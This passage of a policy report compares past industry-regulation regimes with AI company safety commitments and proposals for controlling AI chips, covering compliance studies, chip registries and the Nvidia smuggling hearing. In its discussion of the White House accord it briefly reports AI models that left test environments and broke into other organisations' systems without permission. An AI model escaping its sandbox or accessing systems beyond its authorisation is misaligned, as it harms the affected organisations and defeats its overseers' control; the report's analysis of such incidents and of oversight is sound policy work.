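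The obligation covers anyone in government who could influence tobacco policy, including officials outside the health ministry. Under the guidelines, they should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions* (2026). Governments should also make such meetings public, refuse partnerships with tobacco companies and keep industry employees out of their delegations to treaty meetings. Officials may still ask a manufacturer for sales figures or hear its views on a draft law.

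A separate protocol on smuggling, adopted in 2012, requires governments to track cigarettes through the supply chain and forbids them to delegate that duty to the tobacco industry. The Kimberley Process, by contrast, let diamond traders guarantee one another's goods.

Countries apply Article 5.3 in different ways. A handbook from GGTC (2025), a centre that helps governments resist tobacco industry influence, compares the instructions Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom give their officials on meeting companies and disclosing contacts. It also describes how Finland excluded the tobacco industry from a scheme that makes producers responsible for their waste. Such schemes can give companies a continuing role alongside public authorities.

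### Whether exclusion worked

In the treaty's 2021 progress report, 73% of members said they had taken some measures against interference, almost the same share as in the previous report. But a more detailed count, based on official reports, laws and guidance, found that governments had put only 16% of the guidelines' recommendations into practice.

Part of the problem is that a tobacco company turned away by one ministry can go to another. A health ministry may refuse to see tobacco companies while the finance ministry meets them about taxes and the agriculture ministry supports tobacco farmers. In *Advancing whole-of-government approaches to tobacco control*, Barry, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) studied Article 5.3 in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Uganda, focusing on the difficulty of coordinating policy across government.

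Enforcement often falls to campaigners. Interviewees in WHO (2026) reported that campaigners made up for passive or constrained institutions in Thailand and Iran, and faced legal harassment and threats to their safety in Nigeria. WHO concludes that the rule is inherently fragile in countries that rely mainly on campaigners to enforce it.

The tobacco industry has continued to interfere. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025), which campaigners compile, covered 100 countries and found that interference had increased. It describes companies persuading politicians to delay controls or propose laws that favoured the industry. In Global Issues' *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* (2025), the acting head of the treaty's secretariat accused the industry of trying to stop governments from reaching consensus.

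These findings show that shutting an industry out of formal meetings leaves most of its lobbying power intact, particularly where few officials follow the rule. They do not show that exclusion failed, because tobacco companies might have had more success if they had also held seats, and campaigners may find more interference because they have become better at looking for it. A fair test would compare similar countries before and after they restricted contact, but governments that adopt strict rules probably already care more about reducing smoking.

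### What made the difference

Chemical and drug companies could prosper without making weapons, so a ban on weapons threatened neither. The chemical industry helped design inspections, but the drug industry resisted them, so an industry that sympathizes with a treaty's goal may still oppose the means of enforcing it. Tobacco companies could not prosper in the same way if the tobacco treaty achieved its aim, which is the strongest argument for denying them a seat.

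Trade penalties gave chemical companies a reason to support ratification that biotechnology and tobacco companies lacked. By 1997 the chemical treaty was going to take effect with or without the United States, and American exporters would have faced the penalties if their country stayed out. The biological protocol could not be adopted without American consent, so when the United States rejected it, there was no treaty under which American companies could be penalized as outsiders. The tobacco treaty does not ban trade with non-members. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

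Secrets were also easier to protect in chemical plants than in biological facilities, because inspectors could learn what they needed from a simple test that revealed little else. There was no equally simple test for biology. Inspectors at data centres or evaluators inside AI companies would need a simple test that does not expose the models.

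## What AI companies have already signed, and whether they kept to it

AI companies have made at least five major sets of promises to governments since 2023, and people from the industry can also serve on a new UN scientific panel. Unlike Intelsat's Operating Agreement, none of these arrangements gives a company enforceable duties towards other members. Only the European Union's code of practice is tied to a law with fines.

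| Instrument | Role for companies | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Made promises to one government | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed promises announced by Britain and South Korea | No stated penalty |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Advised on the drafts, then signed | The company must show in another way that it obeys the EU's AI Act |
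| White House accord, September 2026 | Drafted principles and signed beside the US president | No stated penalty |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Signed beside heads of government | No stated penalty |
| UN scientific panel, members appointed February 2026 | No reserved places, but employees can serve as individual experts | Does not apply |

The two White House texts are national agreements, not part of an international regime. They still matter here because their signatories develop many of the world's leading models.

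### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. Heads of government and chief executives then signed the same text on the safety of advanced AI.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four research or campaign groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Together, the lists name nine governments and ten companies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to others, so more may have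 signed since.

The versions also differ in wording. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification to that list.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Neither official list includes xAI, Amazon, Nvidia or any Chinese company. Non-signatories face no direct penalty, because the declaration has no equivalent of the trade restrictions that led countries to join the ozone and diamond regimes.

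The verbs show how much each side promised.

| Subject | Who | Verb | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit | No deadline |
| Testing by independent evaluators | Developers | Commit to support | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Means of shutting a model down, including during training | Developers | Commit | Only operations "within their control" |
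| Clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | "committed to working on" | No date for finishing |
| People removing the safeguards from a model | Developers | Acknowledge the risk | No specific action |
| Constant monitoring and protection for internal researchers | Developers | Recognise the importance | No specific action |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | Recognise the need for clarity | No promise of a law |
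| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commit | Concerns must be about systemic risks |
| Better reporting of serious incidents | Both | Recognise the value | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

Suppose a developer suspects that its finished model could help criminals break into computer networks. It has promised to disclose the risk, but could do so months after release. It has also promised to support outside testing, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If it already gives a testing institute a week with each model, it can carry on as before. If it allows no outside testing, it can argue that testing would not be appropriate, and the signatories have not appointed anyone to judge that claim.

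A stronger sentence elsewhere in the declaration commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. It calls for independent evaluation without adding "where appropriate". But it requires little in a country without such standards, and companies must already follow any that are law. A company that wanted to avoid an outside test could also point to the weaker sentence, which deals specifically with developers.

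The promise about shutdowns is the most definite. It covers training and a company's internal use as well as public products, and some recent accidents happened during internal tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, and the words "within their control" exclude those copies from the promise.

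The text sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. It is hard to tell whether companies weakened it, because the French government may have wanted a voluntary text whether or not companies signed it. Seven weeks earlier, more than 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). France and the United Kingdom had declined to sign that call.

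### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump had told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft did not sign the accord but later signed another text in Paris. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

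The accord has fewer than 400 words. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the faults it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

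Industry leaders appear to have written much of the accord themselves. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", and Elon Musk of xAI described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". The diamond industry also drafted its own guarantees, but governments backed those with border controls, whereas the accord gives officials no comparable power.

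The accord creates no new regulation and has no stated way to hold a company liable for breaking it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. But he thought companies could not just ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. The promises may be partly enforceable under American consumer law, since regulators can pursue companies for deceiving the public about their practices.

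The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The earliest deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet these commitments.

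Like classification societies, the auditors will work for the companies they inspect, but the accord provides for no outside checks or published rankings of their work. The auditors report to a board committee, whose independence will vary by company. For example, Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on its board.

Complying with the accord probably takes only modest changes. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them. OpenAI, for example, has had a board safety committee since 2024. The change would be larger for a company without such a committee or an outside auditor. The clause about breaking into other systems followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its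 models left a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. The companies had strong reasons to prevent a repeat even without an accord.

They also had other ways to influence the government. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In August 2026 the White House invited leading developers to discuss how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the secrecy around the resulting rules and the discontent of smaller companies, a kind of complaint that Stigler's theory predicts. Some developers, including OpenAI, have also proposed binding rules. *Democratic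 Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law.

### Scores for the promises of 2023

Enough time has passed for researchers to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies made them that July, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and publish what their models could and could not do.

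In August 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into specific actions and gave companies credit for each action that the researchers could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average for the 16 companies was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

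A company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and the researchers could count only measures that companies had disclosed. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted vague promises, and some of the commitments are poorly suited to a company that builds products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and disclosures that outsiders can verify. Without them, the public cannot tell whether a company that discloses nothing is keeping its promises.

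The study does not show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, either. The companies that signed first were already testing their models and publishing reports about them, so part of a high score may reflect what they would have done anyway.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing the most severe risks from their models. Four more joined later. The group was broader than those that signed either of the 2026 texts, because it included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American developers.

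Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company would then need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk back down. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not find any. Taken literally, this was the most demanding promise AI companies had made, because it could require them to give up a valuable product. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

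The companies were supposed to publish their plans before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. By the end of that year, 12 of the eventual 20 signatories had published one, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and two colleagues.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 plans on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most of the plans did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise to publish a plan, even if the plan did not bind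 it to very much. One of the researchers, Henry Papadatos, later signed the Paris declaration for his organisation, SaferAI.

Companies have also loosened their safety plans. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to halt training whenever it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance, arguing that stopping would achieve little if others continued. A company that gives up a profitable model bears the full cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Downs and colleagues would expect cooperation to weaken here, because the Seoul commitments provide no way to punish a company that carries on.

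Some evidence points the other way. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The Seoul text calls for this kind of restraint but may not have caused it, since OpenAI by then also faced public anger over its models' break-ins.

A dispute over Google shows how vague wording makes compliance hard to judge. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google had called the early version experimental and maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul signatories had promised transparency, but they had not specifically promised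 to publish a report before making a model available to the public.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes broader grades of companies' safety practices. In December 2025 its panel of outside experts graded eight companies, and none scored above a C+. The panel judged companies against what it thinks they should do, so its grades are less useful than the White House study for deciding whether companies kept their promises.

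### The EU code of practice

The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they obey the EU's AI Act, which sets legal duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet those duties and convince the European Commission by other means that it does. If it doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

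Independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners and representatives of other industries, commented on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the code's drafters. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access.

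The drafts changed in ways that companies wanted. For instance, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess to a list of optional ones. Some governments also wanted a simpler code, so the change alone does not show that industry was responsible. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that the AI Act leaves developers wide discretion and that industry's role in setting standards could dilute the limits on AI systems that act on their own. They also find that the code requires extensive precautions against misuse, which the Act itself covers relatively little. Industry's involvement therefore did not make the code weaker than the law in every respect.

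The final version, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must bring in independent evaluators unless they can show the model is as safe as one already assessed, or they cannot find anyone qualified. After a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days to send the authorities a first report. The Paris signatories, by contrast, only recognised the value of better reporting.

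Much of this was already familiar to the leading developers. In 2025, Stelling and another group of colleagues compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with companies' published documents. For most of the measures, they found relevant statements from at least five companies. The code therefore probably adds mainly legal pressure to do consistently what several companies had said they were doing, though it demands more of companies with weaker practices.

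By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and would later sign the White House accord, neither of which carries fines. This suggests that Meta prefers promises it can break without being fined, but that wouldn't explain why it stayed out of the Paris declaration, which has no penalties either.

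The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether the threat of fines improves compliance. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide who is admitted to a university, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The UN scientific panel

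The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, as industry engineers do on the ozone treaty's panel. The panel publishes reports for governments but may not prescribe policy, and its work does not cover military uses.

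The UN Secretary-General chose the candidates for the panel after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. The list had to balance expertise, region and gender, and normally include no more than two people from the same country or organisation. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed everyone on it by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN.

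The rules bar UN staff from membership but not employees of AI companies. Companies have no right to nominate a representative, and most members come from universities and research institutes, but links to industry are common in this field. One member, Wang Jian, founded the cloud computing business of Alibaba, a Chinese company that develops some of the best-known open models.

Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The founding resolution has much less detail than the ozone panel's rules on what should happen after disclosure, such as when a member must leave a discussion. A researcher whose laboratory depends on a company's money or computers could have a conflict without having worked for the company.

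AI companies currently have less to gain from a place on the UN panel than industry had from a place on the ozone panel, because the ozone panel's advice helped to set deadlines and no limit on AI yet depends on the UN panel's findings. The UN panel also cannot require developers to show it unreleased models or internal test results, so its knowledge of the newest systems depends largely on what companies choose to publish.

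## Agreements on computing power: the part of chip makers and cloud providers

The promises AI companies have signed so far mostly concern their internal activities, which outsiders can see little of. An agreement on computing power, or compute, would instead control the specialised chips needed to train and run their models. The United States already restricts exports of these chips, and researchers have proposed several international versions. Any such agreement would need information from the companies that make, sell and rent out the chips.

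### Why governments can control chips

Developers need chips, data and algorithms to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count, whereas chips are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by Oxford researchers, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore regard chips as the easiest of the three to control in a way that other countries can check.

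Many steps in the production of the most advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the international list of nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Only about one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so an agreement could ignore the chips in phones and cars.

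Governments can also pressure a country by withholding chips. New generations replace old ones within a few years, so a country can't keep up for long by stockpiling.

This concentration makes governments dependent on a few companies. Belfield thinks a basic registry of chips could start with reports from only six: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All six earn money by making, selling or using the chips they would report on.

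### Three proposals and the firms' place in them

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would regulate their own AI developers, and an international agency would check that they did. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The trade restrictions in the ozone and diamond regimes worked in much the same way. Chip companies would report their sales and submit to random audits.

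Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips. The United States and China would initially run the agreement together.

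The Oxford report compares several kinds of agreement by whether countries could verify them. It finds that countries could not reliably verify rules for computation in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious work.

| Proposal | Main rule | Role of firms | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | No large chip sales to countries without approved AI regulation | Report transfers and keep records | An international agency and auditors |
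| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Open their facilities to inspectors | Member states, especially the United States and China |
| Harack and colleagues | Various possible rules | Would have to allow checking equipment in data centres | States check one another |

None of the proposals gives companies a vote on the rules. They differ mainly in how much they rely on information from companies. Belfield starts from an alliance whose members already cooperate on export controls, so company reports are a reasonable first step. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration and want intelligence agencies and police to help find existing chips.

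Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for their plan, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. Belfield's plan would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chip industries, and countries shut out of the market might see it as an unfair division between countries that are allowed advanced AI and countries that are not.

### Following a shipment of chips

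Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia. TSMC makes the chips and knows how many it delivered to Nvidia. It has little reason to under-report the number, because Nvidia's purchase records would reveal the difference. Auditors could also compare both companies' records with sales of the memory that the chips need.

A manufacturer is easier to deceive about who is ordering. A Chinese company might design a chip and order it through a shell company elsewhere. American rules presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that in November the United States reduced the ways to overcome this presumption. This gives a manufacturer that wants the order a stronger reason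 to find out who the customer is.

In Belfield's registry, each chip would have a unique digital identity, and companies would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Nvidia would have a good reason to record the Malaysian sale promptly, since otherwise it could be blamed for whatever the buyer did. The buyer would have less reason to be honest if it planned to resell the chips illegally.

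Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 200 of the 10,000 chips were missing, checking 200 at random would give about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and read each chip's identity from the hardware. The check would miss any chips that were never registered, such as older ones.

Before the sale, Nvidia should find out who owns the buyer, where its money comes from and who will use the chips. Nvidia may know more about the buyer than any official, but it loses revenue if it turns the buyer away. The threat of fines or lost export rights gives it a reason to refuse. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients. An official would now review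 the Malaysian sale before the chips left.

After delivery, a location check could test whether the chips stayed in Malaysia. A trusted server nearby sends a coded challenge that only a particular chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from no more than about 200 km away, which rules out a chip in Beijing. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but the distance would add tens of milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

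Nvidia would probably design the software and control the digital keys. A foreign government would have to trust that nobody had copied a key to another machine near the server. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refuse to update their chips' software. They want inspectors to know where the chips are and have physical access to them.

### Remote customers and data centres

A Chinese developer could rent the 10,000 chips over the internet without moving any of them. The cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. But a provider that asks a large customer awkward questions may lose valuable business to a competitor that doesn't.

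The American export-control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions in this way. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, at about 15,800 units each. The H100 is a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a yardstick. The rule counts linked data centres together and also applies if a provider starts serving such customers later.

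The word "knows" creates a problem because, although American export law does not excuse a company that deliberately ignores warning signs, investigators still have to prove that it did so. A customer could also rent small amounts of computing power from several unrelated providers, none of which would see the whole job. Belfield suggests that governments share summary information about large data centres and cloud jobs, and that auditors receive anonymous reports on how the chips are used.

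Electricity use provides another check on a data centre. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws more than 10 megawatts, which its power supplier would notice. But the electricity bill doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The operator may know, but it has promised its customers confidentiality.

Harack and colleagues propose checking equipment inside data centres and a separate facility that both countries have verified. That facility could analyse confidential records and report only whether the operator had followed the rules. This would serve the same purpose as managed access in chemical plants, but the equipment is not ready for large-scale use.

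The developer has the best record of a training run's total size, but it also has a strong reason to under-report a run that broke the limit, because the extra training could give it a better model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work, including who ran it, on which chips and for which model. They think companies could manipulate the basic version of this log too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

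Some of this reporting has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

### Which earlier designs fit

| Step | Closest earlier design | Main difference |
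|---|---|---|
| Production records | Chemical companies' declarations | Factories use up many chemicals, while a chip lasts for years and can be resold |
| Chip registry | Certificates for rough diamonds | Chips can have individual identities, while dealers mix diamonds from many sources |
| Sales checks | Diamond traders' warranties | Diamond exchanges warn one another about expelled dealers |
| Location checks | Air samples that revealed illegal CFC-11 | Air sampling did not need the violator's cooperation, but a chip has to answer |
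| Customer checks | Classification societies that withdraw certificates | A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately |
| Data-centre inspection | Managed access to chemical plants | Inspectors have no equally simple test for what a computation is doing |
| Training limits | Limits on oil discharges from tankers | A training run leaves no visible slick |

Tankers complied far better with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, which suggests that a limit on training might also meet with poor compliance. Scher and colleagues propose a rule for chips instead, under which nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. This would be about as easy to check as a ballast tank, because inspectors could count the chips without having to know what they were being used for.

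The comparison with ballast tanks fails inside monitored facilities. A separate ballast tank made pollution less likely on every voyage, but a large data centre can run permitted services one day and a forbidden training run the next, so inspectors would still need to check how its operator used the chips.

### How much training the limits allow

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work. Suppose each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum for a common type of calculation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a run of 10²⁴ operations needs

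10²⁴ / (4×10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

or 1,000 chips for 29 days. The table applies the same speed to other thresholds.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chip-days | With 1,000 chips | With 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval required in the 2025 draft | 290 | 7 hours | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | Banned above this level in the 2025 draft | 29,000 | 29 days | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | "Systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act | 290,000 | 9.5 months | 50 years |
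| 10²⁶ | California's law on frontier models, SB 53 | 2.9 million | 8 years | 500 years |

Sixteen unmonitored chips could pass the draft's approval threshold in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. The limit on chips therefore enforces the ban much better than it enforces the approval rule. For smaller runs, the authorities would have to rely more on developers to ask for permission.

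A group could try to avoid the limit by connecting many small sites. If the connections caused no delay, 63 sites with 16 chips each could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. In practice connections slow training, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will largely overcome this problem. Inspectors would then need to look for large buildings and also for patterns in purchases and network traffic.

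The draft's ban would also affect many organisations outside the leading AI companies. Renting 29,000 chip-days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.4 million. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ operations. The draft would let people keep using R1 but would ban training a new model on that scale.

The American rule on remote access allows more computing than the draft does. Under it, a Chinese company could rent 760 H100s and complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. Such a run would not defeat the rule's purpose, which is to limit China's access to large amounts of computing power, whereas the draft is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere.

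Any fixed threshold will become more permissive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chip-days today would take about 3,200 in two years. They want limits on research partly for this reason, although a research ban would be much harder to verify than a chip count.

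### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. But on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

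McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, draws on New York Times reporting to describe warning signs that were visible much earlier. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. Three weeks before the move, the United States had banned sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained billions of dollars in financing and spent billions on chips. Because the buyer was Singaporean on paper, sellers did not need a licence.

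Nvidia's list controlled only Nvidia's own sales, and Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A shared registry might have exposed this, because it would have recorded every seller's deliveries.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Investigators have not yet established what the company knew. It may have believed its own denials or avoided questions whose answers would have cost it sales. Either way, a government that relied on those denials would have been misled.

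Company checks were of some use in this case, since Nvidia eventually identified a problem and stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Megaspeed had bought large numbers of chips before Nvidia made its checks, and Nvidia could not force Megaspeed to let it inspect the chips. Nvidia has since introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, created the post of chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls.

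Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire thinks the affair shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. The public still does not know how many chips reached China, and one of the main purposes of a registry would be to count them. The affair also weakens Belfield's 2024 judgement that smuggling was relatively small, but nobody can say by how much without a count.

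### Outside estimates of training compute

Governments also need to know how much computation developers use, and outside estimates have proved unreliable. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

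An outsider estimating how much computation a developer used usually has to guess how many chips ran, for how long and how efficiently. If each guess is twice the true figure, the estimate is eight times the true amount. The type of calculation also matters, because chips work faster with less precise numbers.

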